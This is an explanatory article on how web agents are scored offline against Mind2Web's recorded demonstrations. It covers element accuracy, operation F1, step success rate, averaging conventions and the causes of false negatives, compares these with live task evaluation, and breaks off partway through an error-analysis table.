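# Offline step-match metrics for web agents and how they compare with live task success

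## How a web agent is scored on recorded demonstrations

A web agent is a language model, or a program built around one, that carries out tasks on websites by choosing actions such as clicking, typing and selecting from a menu. It is a type of GUI agent, a class that also includes agents for phone and desktop interfaces. Researchers evaluate web agents in broadly two ways. In live evaluation, they let the agent act on a working website and judge whether it completed the task. In offline evaluation, they show the agent saved pages, ask what it would do next on each one, and compare its answer with what a person did there.

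Most offline scores for web agents trace back to Mind2Web, a dataset that Deng, Gu and colleagues assembled at Ohio State University (*MIND2WEB*, 2023). Two years later, Xue, Qi and colleagues still counted it as the most widely used offline benchmark (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025).

### An action has three parts

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) define an action as a triple (e, o, v), where e is the element on the page, o is the operation to perform on it, and v is the value that some operations need. Their example task is to rent a truck at the lowest rate on a vehicle-rental website. Clicking the "Find Your Truck" button needs no value, while typing in a date box needs one, such as 12/10/2023. Deng and colleagues represent an action as a pair of element and operation, with the value attached to the operation.

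A demonstration is the recorded sequence of pages and actions with which a human annotator completed a task. For the truck, it might look like this (the button and the date come from Zheng and colleagues, the rest is made up for illustration):

| Step | Element | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick-up location box | Type | Columbus |
| 2 | Pick-up date box | Type | 12/10/2023 |
| 3 | "Find Your Truck" button | Click | none |
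| 4 | "Sort by" menu | Select | Price, low to high |
| 5 | "Reserve" button beside the first truck | Click | none |

Each row holds the reference action for its step, which a scorer compares with the agent's prediction. A valid action is any action that advances the task from the current page, whether or not the annotator took it. On most rental sites, typing the date before the city would be valid at step 1, even though it is not the reference action.

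### How Deng and colleagues collected Mind2Web

The team picked three to five websites in each of 31 domains, based on popularity in the United States. It hired annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each annotator chose a website, looked at ten sample tasks from ChatGPT for ideas, and proposed new tasks. Proposals had to describe a goal without spelling out the steps. The first author reviewed them and chose which tasks to have recorded.

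The annotator recorded each step using two windows. Clicking an element in the browser window only highlighted it, because the tool blocked the real click. The annotator then chose the operation in a separate dialogue window, and the tool carried it out. This gives every step one unambiguous element and operation. The tool also offered Hover and Press Enter, but the final dataset merges both into Click, leaving Click, Type and Select. For actions with real consequences, such as scheduling an appointment, annotators used "Click (Fake)", which the tool recorded as an ordinary click but never sent to the website. The last step of the truck rental would be a natural case.

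The authors then checked every demonstration and discarded 61 of the 2,411 tasks, leaving 2,350 across 137 websites. The average task takes 7.3 actions. The average page has 1,135 elements, compared with 28 in MiniWoB++ and 38 in WebShop, two earlier simulated benchmarks, by the authors' count.

A recorded demonstration is stored as a list of steps. According to the dataset card by OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State group that produced the data, each step contains the page's HTML from before the action, the operation and its value, the elements that count as correct, and the other candidate elements on the page.

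Deng and colleagues set aside 1,009 tasks for training and divided the rest into three test splits, according to how unfamiliar the material would be to a model trained on the first part. Many later papers use a version with screenshots, OSU NLP Group's *Multimodal Mind2Web*, in which people checked that the test pages had rendered properly. Its test splits carry the same names and are smaller:

| Test split | What the trained model has not seen | Tasks, original | Tasks, screenshot version | Steps, screenshot version |
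|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | the tasks (it has seen the websites) | 252 | 177 | 1,339 |
| Cross-Website | the websites (it has seen their domains) | 177 | 142 | 1,019 |
| Cross-Domain | two whole domains, Information and Service | 912 | 694 | 4,060 |

Anyone comparing scores between papers should check which version each paper used. (The number 177 appears in both columns, for different splits, which does not help.)

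### What the cleaning removed

Mind2Web's demonstrations are deliberately tidier than ordinary website visits. Before recording, annotators explored the site and practised the task, closing pop-up windows and clearing CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep bots out) so that neither would reappear in the recording. They then returned to the homepage, reset whatever they had changed, and recorded the demonstration.

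During verification, reviewers also deleted unnecessary steps, such as closing an advertisement, from 187 of the retained tasks. They made start and end points consistent. For example, if the task was to find a certain item, the recording could end at the search results without a click on the item. In 390 tasks, about one in six, they edited the task description to match the recorded actions. If the truck task's description had not mentioned Columbus, a reviewer would have noticed the city in the recording and added it.

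These choices have good reasons. An agent cannot guess a city that nobody mentioned, and Deng and colleagues left out pop-ups because they might make the scoring ambiguous, though they acknowledged that such interruptions are a significant part of the real web. But as a result, each recording shows only one uninterrupted way to complete the task, performed by someone who already knew how. Editing the description makes this a fair way to complete the task but not the only one, since a description that names the city and the date still leaves open which to enter first.

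### Scoring a step without taking it

The scorer grades each step separately, without executing the action the agent predicts.

Zheng and colleagues write the agent's choice at step t as

aₜ = π(sₜ, T, {a₁, …, aₜ₋₁})

where π is the agent, sₜ the current page, T the task, and the last term the list of actions so far. On a live website those earlier actions are the agent's own, and the page sₜ is whatever they led to. Offline evaluation swaps out both. Marking the demonstrator's pages and actions with a star, the agent's prediction offline is

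âₜ = π(s*ₜ, T, {a*₁, …, a*ₜ₋₁})

and the scorer compares âₜ with the reference action a*ₜ. The list of starred actions is the recorded history: the demonstrator's earlier actions, given to the agent in place of its own.

If an agent types the date into the location box at step 2 of the truck rental, the scorer marks that step as a failure. At step 3, the agent still receives the page as the annotator left it, along with a history in which Columbus and then 12/10/2023 were typed into the correct boxes. The mistake therefore doesn't carry over, and the agent earns full credit for step 3 if it picks the "Find Your Truck" button.

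An agent that types the date first, planning to enter the city next, also can't show that its plan would have worked. The annotator never produced a page with the date filled in and the city blank, so the scorer doesn't have one. In the screenshot version, the three test splits contain 6,418 such questions in total, and the answer to one doesn't affect the next.

In practice an agent rarely reads the whole saved page. MindAct, the agent that Deng and colleagues built for their own experiments, first uses a small language model to rank the elements and keep the top 50, and then has a larger model choose among them in multiple-choice questions. Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-made model evaluations, uses the same format in its *Mind2Web* implementation, with "None of the above" always listed as option A. Its maintainers last updated the scorer in December 2025, so this is not a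 dead method. (Their documentation is inconsistent about the default data: one passage names the training set and another the Cross-Domain split. A score from this tool needs its split stated.)

The usual metrics compare the agent's prediction with the reference. Element accuracy measures whether the element matches, operation F1 measures how closely the operation and its value match, and step success rate is the share of steps where both match.

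### Judging the outcome on a live website

Live evaluation does not use a reference action. The agent acts, the website responds, and the agent has to handle the result, including its own mistakes and the pop-ups that Mind2Web's annotators had closed in advance. A person or an automated evaluator then decides whether the run succeeded.

Zheng and colleagues built a tool that turns the agent's predicted triple into a real browser event. They paired each agent with a human annotator, who watched every step and decided whether the task was complete. The annotator also stopped the agent from logging in, making final submissions or doing anything else potentially harmful.

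A program can judge a run if people tell it beforehand what to look for. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) took tasks from Mind2Web, redid them on the current websites, and marked "key nodes", the points that any successful route has to pass through. Their program checks for these mostly by the page's address and otherwise by the element or its value, and a task counts as complete only when the agent has reached all of them. For the truck, the key nodes might be a results page for Columbus on the right date and a list sorted by price. An agent that entered the date first would pass. This method checks milestones along the way rather than only the outcome, but it leaves the agent free to choose how to reach them.

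The remaining option is to use another model as the judge. Xue and colleagues built WebJudge, which takes the task description, the agent's actions and its screenshots. It lists the requirements the task implies, keeps the screenshots that seem relevant to them, and returns success or failure. Its verdicts agree with human judges about 85% of the time. They released it with Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026) follows the same procedure, with a real browser session, a fixed step limit, and OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge.

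### Why researchers scored offline anyway

If live evaluation is so much closer to real use, offline scoring needs some defence. It has a decent one.

One advantage of offline scoring is its low cost. Xue and colleagues judged live runs of six agents by hand, with at least two people labeling each run and a third settling disagreements. Offline, comparing a prediction with a stored answer costs next to nothing, and researchers can run all the steps in parallel because they are independent. The number of steps is also fixed in advance, whereas in a live run it depends on what the agent does. On Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, the model charges for one pass over the live tasks range from $5.03 to $1,609.92. The maintainers warned on October 5, 2026 that double counting had inflated some of these costs by a factor of two, so the top figure may be about half that. Researchers still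 have to pay to run the model offline, and Deng and colleagues could afford to run GPT-4 on only 50 tasks per split.

A saved page also stays the same, so two groups can test two agents a year apart on identical material. Live websites change. About a year after Mind2Web came out, Pan and colleagues found that 96 of the 780 tasks they had selected no longer worked on the live websites. Xue and colleagues later sampled 650 tasks and judged 47% of them either invalid or paired with an outdated demonstration. These figures can also be used to argue against offline scoring, because a benchmark of saved pages will go on rewarding an agent for a route that no longer works on the real website. That may not matter much for comparing agents with one another, but it might for predicting how well an agent will do on today's web.

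Offline scoring is also safer and doesn't need a person to monitor the agent, because the agent only names its next action and cannot, for example, book a truck by accident. Zheng and colleagues noticed that their agents could produce harmful actions during live runs, and they checked every action by hand before allowing it.

### The warning in the original paper

In the limitations section of the Mind2Web paper, Deng and colleagues acknowledged the main weakness of using saved pages: "the task will fail immediately if an action was not cached during data collection". They added that because a task often has several paths to completion, this could produce false negatives, where the scorer marks correct behaviour as wrong.

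The scorer accepts some elements that have the same effect as the recorded one, such as the text inside a button. This covers only elements on the same page, so it doesn't help an agent that takes the steps in a different order, for example by typing the date first. The raw data include the network traffic from each recording, in the hope that later researchers could replay some of it and let agents explore a little. The paper also called live evaluation with human assistance a very promising direction, and three of its authors, Boyuan Zheng, Huan Sun and Yu Su, pursued it in the work with Zheng's live-testing tool.

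## Calculating element accuracy, operation F1 and step success rate

All the usual scores come from comparing the agent's element and operation with the reference on every saved page. Mind2Web (Deng et al.) sets out the calculation. Later papers mostly keep the metric names, even when they compute the metrics differently.

### Which elements count as correct

A web page is made of nested elements. The "Find Your Truck" button on the rental site, for example, may contain a text element and an icon element. The elements inside another element are its descendants, and the elements that contain it are its ancestors. Clicking the text has the same effect as clicking the button, so if the annotator selected the text and the agent picks the button, a scorer that requires an exact match would mark a correct answer wrong.

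Deng and colleagues avoid this by building a set of accepted elements for each step:

1. Start from the element that the annotator selected.
2. Find the nearest clickable element, which is either that element itself or one of its ancestors.
3. Add all the visible descendants of the clickable element that lie inside its box, meaning the rectangle it occupies once the browser has drawn the page.

For the truck button, the set contains the button, the text and the icon, no matter which one the annotator selected. The condition about the box is presumably meant to handle menus. In the HTML, a menu heading can contain its whole drop-down list, even though the browser draws the list below the heading, and picking an entry from the list is not the same as clicking the heading.

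The team hand-checked 100 cases in which the rule had moved up from the annotator's element to a different one, and reported that the check confirmed the approach. The check would not have covered at least one kind of error, in which the scorer accepts a wrong element without the rule moving up. For example, suppose the search results show each truck as a clickable card with a "Save for later" heart in the corner. If the annotator clicked the card, the scorer would also accept the heart because it is a visible descendant inside the card's box, even though it does something else.

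The rule can also be too strict. A second search button in the page header may do the same job as the first, and a calendar icon may set the same date as the box beside it. Neither is an ancestor or a descendant of the recorded element, so choosing either counts as wrong. ScribeAgent later addressed this problem by re-scoring its agent's predictions.

Once the set exists, the comparison is simple. Writing Aₜ for the accepted elements at step t and êₜ for the element the agent picked,

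element score at step t = 1 if êₜ is in Aₜ, and 0 otherwise.

Element accuracy is the average of these scores.

### Scoring the operation by its words

The operation gets partial credit. F1 is a standard measure of overlap between two sets of tokens, which here are roughly the words and numbers separated by spaces. Precision is the share of predicted tokens that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of reference tokens that also occur in the prediction, and F1 combines them:

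F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Operation F1 is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the total number of tokens in the prediction and the reference. For example, if the reference is "TYPE New York City" and the prediction is "TYPE New York", all three predicted tokens are in the reference, so precision is 1. Three of the four reference tokens are in the prediction, so recall is 0.75. F1 is therefore 6/7, or about 0.86.

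That calculation counts the word TYPE as a token. Deng and colleagues do not specify whether it should be one. They write that operation F1 equals plain accuracy for Click and takes the typed or selected value into account for the other operations, which fits either reading. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Ponder & Press*, describe the metric as a comparison between the two values only. The choice changes the scores a good deal:

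| Reference | Prediction | F1, operation word counted | F1, values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TYPE New York City | TYPE New York | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| TYPE Chicago | TYPE Boston | 0.50 | 0 |
| SELECT Price, low to high | SELECT Price, high to low | 1 | 1 |
| CLICK | CLICK | 1 | 1 |
| TYPE Chicago | CLICK | 0 | 0 |

The second row is the most worrying. An agent that searches for trucks in Boston when the user wants Chicago has done nothing useful, but the first convention still gives it half the credit for the operation because it typed something.

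The third row shows a worse problem, which doesn't depend on the convention. The usual form of token F1 ignores word order, so sorting the trucks from most to least expensive scores a perfect 1 even when the instruction was to do the opposite. Comparing the full strings would catch this error.

It is also unclear how the scoring handles capitalisation. One of the sample prompts in the Mind2Web paper includes a recorded history in which the annotator typed "SPRINGFIELD" on an airline site. The paper does not describe any step for normalising capitalisation. Without one, an agent that typed "Springfield" would get no credit for the value.

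The evaluation code that Deng and colleagues released with the dataset determines these details. Anyone who recomputes the metric should use the code's rule and state it, because a paper and its code can differ. Wang and colleagues found such a discrepancy in OmniACT, an offline benchmark of desktop and web tasks. Its published formula calculates one of the scores only over action sequences that match the reference, but the released script also included mismatched sequences, which made the reported scores much lower. They followed the formula and left the published figures out of their comparison.

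### Four steps, worked through

A step succeeds only if the element and the operation are both correct. The natural reading is that the operation must match exactly, so a step with an operation F1 of 0.86 would fail.

Here is a shortened version of the truck task that ends with the sorted list, like the Mind2Web tasks that stop at the search results. The predictions are made up, and the F1 scores include the operation word.

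| Step | Reference action | Agent's prediction | Element | Operation F1 | Step success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Location box, TYPE Columbus | Location box, TYPE Columbus OH | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | Date box, TYPE 12/10/2023 | Calendar icon beside the box, CLICK | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | "Find Your Truck" button, CLICK | Text inside the button, CLICK | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | "Sort by" menu, SELECT Price, low to high | The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |

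Element accuracy for this task is 3/4, or 75%. Operation F1 is (0.80 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 70%. Step success is 2/4, or 50%. Because at least one step failed, the task counts as a failure in the offline task success rate.

The two failed steps are not obviously mistakes. On most rental sites, "Columbus OH" would find the same city, and the icon would open a calendar with the right date. Step 3 passes only because of the accepted set.

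### Averaging by task or by step

To get from single tasks to a whole test split, Deng and colleagues average twice. They calculate each metric within each task, and then average the results over the tasks. The alternative is to pool all the steps and average once. If task j has nⱼ steps, of which sⱼ succeed, and there are N tasks,

average by task = (1/N) × Σⱼ (sⱼ / nⱼ)

average by step = Σⱼ sⱼ / Σⱼ nⱼ

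offline task success rate = the share of tasks with sⱼ = nⱼ

Suppose the split consists of the four-step task above, with two successful steps, and a twelve-step task with three. The step success rate is (50% + 25%)/2 = 37.5% when averaged by task, and 5/16 ≈ 31% when averaged by step. Averaging by task gives every task the same weight, so a step in the short task counts three times as much as a step in the long one. If an agent does better on short tasks, its score is higher when averaged by task than by step.

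This happens with real agents as well. In *Why Generate a Click?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained small add-on components that read a web agent's next action from its internal states, instead of having the agent write it out. They scored the same agents in two ways. Their main results leave out 372 steps whose target they could not show to the agent. A plain average over steps, calculated from their breakdown by operation, reproduces these scores. In an appendix, they counted the 372 steps as failures and averaged by task. The figures below are step success rates for their smaller agent without the add-on. The middle column follows from the paper's step counts but does not appear in the paper.

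| Split | By step, 372 steps left out | By step, 372 steps counted as failures | By task, 372 steps counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 46.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| Cross-Website | 40.9% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| Cross-Domain | 44.3% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

On the first two splits, changing the averaging method alone adds about two points. On Cross-Website, this gain outweighs the extra failures, so the stricter-sounding procedure gives the higher score. Two points is a typical margin between competing agents in these papers. Adding the new components to the same agent raised its by-task score by 1.1 points on Cross-Task, 2.0 on Cross-Website and 0.3 on Cross-Domain.

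Papers don't always make clear which average they use. Wang and colleagues define step success as "measured among all steps", which could mean a plain average over steps.

### What MindAct scored in 2023

Deng and colleagues' published scores for MindAct are still a common point of reference, and Gan and colleagues copied its step success rates into their comparison table in 2026. MindAct's larger model was either a version of Google's Flan-T5 that Deng's team fine-tuned on the training split or an OpenAI model prompted with three worked examples.

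| Model inside MindAct | Split | Element accuracy | Operation F1 | Step success rate | Offline task success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | Cross-Task | 55.1% | 75.7% | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Cross-Website | 42.0% | 65.2% | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| Flan-T5-XL | Cross-Domain | 42.1% | 66.5% | 39.6% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4 (50 tasks per split) | Cross-Task | 41.6% | 60.6% | 36.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4 (50 tasks per split) | Cross-Website | 35.8% | 51.1% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
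| GPT-4 (50 tasks per split) | Cross-Domain | 37.1% | 46.5% | 26.4% | 2.0% |

Step success can never exceed element accuracy, and for Flan-T5-XL it is only about three percentage points lower. On Cross-Task, about 94% of the steps where this agent chose the right element also had the right operation, so its step success rate mostly measures whether it found the element. For GPT-4 on Cross-Domain, that share falls to 71%, so the operation mattered more.

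The offline task success rates are based on very few completed tasks. On Cross-Task, 5.2% of 252 tasks is 13. The smaller Flan-T5-Large completed 18, or 7.1%, despite a lower step success rate of 50.3%. A difference of five tasks is little reason to prefer it. Each of GPT-4's 2.0% figures is one task out of 50.

GPT-4's other scores need similar care. Deng and colleagues also scored the other models on the same 50-task subsets, and Flan-T5-XL did worse there than on the full splits:

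| Split | Flan-T5-XL, full split | Flan-T5-XL, same 50 tasks | GPT-4, same 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 52.0% | 47.9% | 36.2% |
| Cross-Website | 38.9% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Cross-Domain | 39.6% | 34.6% | 26.4% |

On Cross-Website, the gap between the two models shrinks from 8.8 points to 3.2 when both are tested on the same tasks. Flan-T5-Large beats the smaller Flan-T5-Base by 5.7 points on the full Cross-Domain split but trails it by half a point on the subset, so Deng and colleagues' conclusion that the relative performance of the methods stayed the same on the subsets is not quite right. Fifty tasks are too few to settle small differences between agents, though they are enough to show large ones.

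Some of the variation comes from MindAct, which shuffles the candidate elements and groups them at random into multiple-choice questions. A different shuffle can change the answer. Over five runs, the step success rates of the Flan-T5 models had standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points.

The answer format had a far bigger effect. When Deng and colleagues had Flan-T5-Base write out the target element, its step success rate on Cross-Task was 17.5%. The same base model reached 41.0% when it chose the element from multiple-choice options. A published score therefore measures the whole agent, including its answer format, rather than the model alone.

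GPT-3.5 illustrates the same point, with element accuracy of only about 20% on all three splits. Deng and colleagues found that it tended to choose "None of the above", on the grounds that the task couldn't be finished on the current page. They acknowledge that this is more or less true, since most tasks take several pages.

### The ceiling set by the candidate ranker

MindAct can choose only from the elements that its small ranking model has shortlisted. Deng and colleagues measured how often the target element was among the top 50, a figure known as Recall@50. This figure is an upper limit on element accuracy and therefore on step success rate.

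| Split | Recall@50 | Element accuracy, Flan-T5-XL | Share of reachable targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 88.9% | 55.1% | 62% |
| Cross-Website | 85.3% | 42.0% | 49% |
| Cross-Domain | 85.7% | 42.1% | 49% |

(The last column divides the second figure by the first. It is approximate, because the two may not use the same average.)

Even a perfect second model would fail on 11 to 15% of the steps, because the target is missing from its options. The best it could do is answer "None of the above", which is sensible given those options but still scores zero. The upper limit on offline task success is lower still, because one missing target fails the whole task.

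Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the top 10 candidates, rather than 50, to save money. They do not report recall for the top 10, but it cannot be higher than for the top 50. The comparison with Flan-T5-XL is therefore unequal even on the same 50 tasks, in addition to the difference in fine-tuning.

Filtering before the ranking may add to this loss. Deng and colleagues first removed elements that were invisible or carried little meaning, which roughly halved the average number per page, to 580. In the training data, 94.7% of the target elements survived this step. If Recall@50 was calculated only on the surviving targets, the total loss would be about 16 to 19%. That would be consistent with the statement in *SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) that candidate generation removes around 20% of the correct elements, but Deng and colleagues do not say whether they calculated it this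 way.

### Why a high operation F1 means little

Wang and colleagues built an agent in two parts. A general model such as GPT-4o reads the screenshot, names the operation and describes the target in words, and a smaller model then finds that target on the screen. As a test of the metric, they kept the predicted elements and replaced every operation with CLICK. On Multimodal Mind2Web, with GPT-4o describing the targets, this produced:

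| Split | Operation F1, GPT-4o's choice | Operation F1, always CLICK | Step success, GPT-4o's choice | Step success, always CLICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 72.6% | 83.5% | 37.0% | 32.7% |
| Cross-Website | 72.3% | 80.8% | 36.8% | 32.2% |
| Cross-Domain | 71.6% | 83.8% | 39.4% | 35.5% |

An agent that never types anything gets the higher operation F1 on every split, by 8 to 12 points, but its step success rate drops because it fails every step that requires typing or selecting. Wang and colleagues moved operation F1 out of their main results for this reason.

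Most recorded actions are clicks. In the steps Gan and colleagues used, clicks make up 83% of actions on Cross-Task, 80% on Cross-Website and 83% on Cross-Domain. Always answering CLICK scores 1 on click steps and 0 on the rest, so its average F1 is close to the share of clicks.

A program that always gives the same answer scores 83.5%, compared with 75.7% for MindAct, the best agent of 2023. This gap doesn't show that MindAct was worse at choosing operations. When the ranker drops the target, MindAct may reject every option and return no operation, whereas the program always returns one and so gets credit on those steps too. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower F1 scores of agents that choose from HTML to these lost targets.

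A rough correction is to divide MindAct's F1 by Recall@50, which assumes that MindAct scored zero whenever its target was missing. The corrected F1 is about 85% on Cross-Task, slightly above the score for always clicking, and 76% and 78% on the other two splits, still below it. These figures are only indicative, because the tests differ in other ways. Deng and colleagues used the original dataset, while Wang and colleagues say they used the screenshot version but give the original's task counts for its splits. It therefore remains unclear whether MindAct was better or worse than always clicking. The case against the metric doesn't depend on this comparison, because Wang and colleagues changed only the operation within their own agent.

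Other results show the same pattern. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on Cross-Website, the general vision model Qwen-VL had a higher operation F1 than SeeClick, the agent they built from it (83.5% against 80.6%), but a much lower step success rate (9.2% against 16.4%). In Gan and colleagues' appendix, step success on Cross-Task ranges from 45.5% to 50.1% across six versions of their agent, while operation F1 stays between 84.6% and 85.0%, barely above the score for always clicking.

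Step success rate is more informative when broken down by operation. On Cross-Website, Gan and colleagues' smaller baseline agent succeeded on 45.8% of the click steps, 24.2% of the typing steps and 14.8% of the selecting steps. With the new components, it succeeded on 46.0%, 33.3% and 39.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the 192 steps that were not clicks, about a fifth of the total. Operation F1 rose by less than a point.

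### How later papers change the procedure

Researchers who kept the metric names often changed the options the agent chooses from, what counts as a match, or which steps they include.

| Procedure | What the agent chooses from | When the element is correct | Steps whose target is not shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Up to 50 elements that a model ranked highest | It belongs to the accepted set | Fail |
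| Cheng and colleagues | Any point in a screenshot of 1920 × 1080 pixels | The point falls inside the target's box | Avoided by cropping around the target |
| Gan and colleagues, main results | Up to 64 numbered boxes in a window of 1280 × 1000 pixels | It belongs to the accepted set | Left out |
| Gan and colleagues, appendix | The same | The same | Fail |

SeeClick works from screenshots and outputs a pair of coordinates rather than naming an element. Cheng and colleagues count a prediction as correct if the point falls inside the target's box, so a click on the text inside a button counts as a click on the button. But a point can lie in several elements at once. Gan and colleagues found that a larger candidate element encloses the target in 82% of their Mind2Web test steps. An agent aiming for the larger element could be marked correct because its point landed inside the target.

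Random hits are not a serious concern. When Wang and colleagues tried an agent that always pointed at the centre of the screen, its element accuracy was between 0.6% and 1.6%. Comparing SeeClick with MindAct, Cheng and colleagues note that finding the right pixel is harder than choosing from a list. SeeClick's 25.5% on Cross-Task is therefore not directly comparable with MindAct's 52.0%.

A Mind2Web page saved as one image can be very tall. Cheng and colleagues give 1920 × 12,000 pixels as an example. When the target is not near the top, they crop a normal-sized screenshot at a random position around it. Gan and colleagues also choose a window at a random height that keeps the target in view.

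Both procedures use the correct answer to decide what the agent will see, so the agent never has to scroll or work out that the button it needs is further down the page, as it would on a live website. MindAct's shortlist contains the 50 candidates that a trained model ranked as most plausible, and it sometimes lacks the target. Gan and colleagues draw 64 boxes, which always include the target alongside randomly selected wrong options. Choosing among random elements should be easier than choosing among plausible ones. Gan and colleagues treat other agents' published scores in their table only as reference points, because those agents used their own candidate sets or the full page.

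**Excluded steps.** The 372 steps that Gan and colleagues left out of their main results are 5.8% of the screenshot version's test steps. Because they reported results with and without these steps, readers can calculate the effect of leaving them out. The omission is easy to miss in a paper that gives only the smaller step count, but a reader can check for it by comparing that count with the number of steps in the full splits.

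**Unsupported actions.** Some agents and datasets have actions that others lack, such as scrolling or giving the user a written answer. Gan and colleagues also tested on GUIAct, another collection of recorded web tasks, once without the scrolling and answering steps and once with them:

| GUIAct test set | Without scroll and answer steps | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step tasks | 84.1% (1,089 steps) | 78.9% (1,410 steps) |
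| Multi-step tasks | 56.1% (421 steps) | 63.5% (854 steps) |

These are again step success rates for the smaller agent without the add-on. Including the extra actions lowers one score by five points and raises the other by seven, so leaving out unsupported actions doesn't reliably raise an agent's score, though it does change which actions the score covers.

Mind2Web records Hover and Press Enter as Click, so a scorer has to rename the agent's predictions in the same way, or an agent that hovers over the right menu will fail. Even then, if an agent presses Enter in the search box where the annotator clicked the search button, the operations match but the elements don't.

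If the typed text must match exactly, "Columbus OH" fails when the reference is "Columbus". A scorer can instead accept any operation whose F1 reaches a set threshold. In the four-step example, a threshold of 0.8 would make step 1 a success and raise the task's step success rate from 50% to 75%.

The right F1 threshold depends on how the scorer counts tokens. When the correct operation is "TYPE Chicago", a rule that accepts an F1 of 0.5 or more would pass "TYPE Boston" if TYPE counts as a token, but reject it if only the values count. A paper needs to report the counting rule along with the threshold to fully specify its metric.

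Tables in new papers usually combine new results with figures copied from earlier papers. Wang and colleagues list SeeClick's step success rates on the three splits as 23.7%, 18.8% and 20.2%, citing the SeeClick paper by Cheng and colleagues. The results table in that paper has 25.5%, 16.4% and 20.8%. Both sets average 20.9%, so they may come from different versions of the paper. The Cross-Website scores differ by 2.4 points, which is more than some reported improvements.

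**Corrected data.** The reference actions can change too. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents on recorded demonstrations, lists noisy action labels among the weaknesses of existing datasets and uses a corrected version of the screenshot data, Multimodal-Mind2Web-v2. Correcting the reference actions changes which predictions match, even if the scoring code stays the same. Scores on the two versions therefore aren't comparable, and comparing an older agent with a new one requires running both on the same version.

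## When a valid action is marked wrong

Correcting the reference actions solves only part of the problem. Single-path scoring, the standard method, accepts only the recorded action, performed on its target or an equivalent element. If the agent chooses a different valid action, the scorer marks it wrong, producing a false negative even though the reference is correct.

### Six causes of false negatives

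Mind2Web's rule can mark an equivalent element wrong because it accepts only the nearest clickable element and what lies inside it, not elements beside it or further up the DOM tree. *ScribeAgent* (Shen, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of search results where the "next page" button and the number of the next page lead to the same place. *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) describes a price filter with a checkbox and a link beside it, where clicking either has the same effect. It also reports that agents chose the parent of the recorded element, which the rule rejects even though a click there would have worked in a browser.

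An agent may also fill in a form in a different order from the annotator, for example by entering the date of a flight before the destination, as Shen and colleagues point out. The number of steps marked wrong grows with the length of the form. Suppose a form has four boxes, which the annotator filled in from first to last and the agent fills in from last to first. At the first step, the agent chooses the last box and is marked wrong. At the second step, the saved page shows the first box filled in, and the agent is marked wrong again for choosing the last box. It matches the annotator only when the last box is the only one left, so three of its four steps are marked wrong. An agent that picks an empty box at random would match 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1 ≈ 2.1 of the four steps on average. On a live website, both agents would have completed the form.

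Sometimes the agent takes another route to the same page. In one of Röder and colleagues' examples, the task is to buy Nike shoes, and the agent opens the Nike brand page where the annotator opened the "Shoes" category. In another, it uses the search bar where the annotator applied filters. The scorer can mark the search wrong at more than one step. It puts the agent back on the annotator's route after the first mismatch, and because many websites show the search bar on every page, the agent can use it again.

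The agent may type a value that differs from the reference but has the same effect. On the truck-rental site, "Columbus OH" would probably find the same city as "Columbus", but the step fails if the scorer requires an exact match. Neither Shen and colleagues nor Röder and colleagues count such cases separately, so it is hard to tell how common they are.

A harmless extra step also fails. Shen and colleagues' agent clicks on a text box before typing in it, as many people do. Mind2Web expects the typing straight away, because selecting the box was not an action of its own in the recording tool. The agent fails the step and gets no second chance, since the next saved page already has the text in the box. On a live website, this habit would cost one extra action per box. Closing an advertisement fails in the same way, because the reviewers deleted such steps from the recordings. (Strictly speaking,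 closing an advertisement that isn't in the way doesn't advance the task, so it is a borderline case of a valid action.)

The last cause is that the agent and the annotator may stop at different points. Mind2Web has no operation for "finished". If the annotator's final step was to open the details of the cheapest truck, but the agent considers the sorted list a good enough answer, the agent has no prediction that could match that step. An agent that would continue past the annotator's final step is not penalized, because the scorer does not evaluate anything after the recording ends.

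Some phone benchmarks do score whether the agent stops at the right point, which can greatly affect the results. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) tests phone agents on saved screens and includes a Finish action. In one simple configuration, GPT-4.1 mini got every step right on 5.9% of tasks, or 34.1% when the Finish step was left out. Many of the failures on the Finish step are probably real mistakes, such as carrying on after reaching the goal. Others may reflect where the annotator chose to stop, and the two percentages don't show how many there are of each kind.

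### Wrong labels are a different problem

In all six cases the reference action is correct, and the only problem is that the scorer rejects other valid actions. In other cases the reference itself is sometimes wrong. The recorded action may not fit the task, or the saved screenshot may not show the page the annotator acted on.

Accepting more actions would fix the kinds of false negative described above, but a wrong label has to be removed from the data, as in the corrected version of Mind2Web that Yang and colleagues used. Otherwise the scorer still credits any agent that repeats the annotator's mistake. A wrong label can therefore raise or lower a score, whereas a missing alternative can only lower it.

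### Sorting one agent's errors by hand

Röder and colleagues ran a modified version of the SeeAct agent (Zheng et al., 2024) with six models on 90 Mind2Web tasks, which contain 490 steps. SeeAct first has a model describe the next action in words, then matches that description to an element on the page.

For one of the models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, they went through the errors on the 168 steps from the Cross-Website split and sorted them by hand. They give only percentages, but the percentages fit a total of 79 errors:

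| Category | Share of errors | Implied number | Was the agent's action valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
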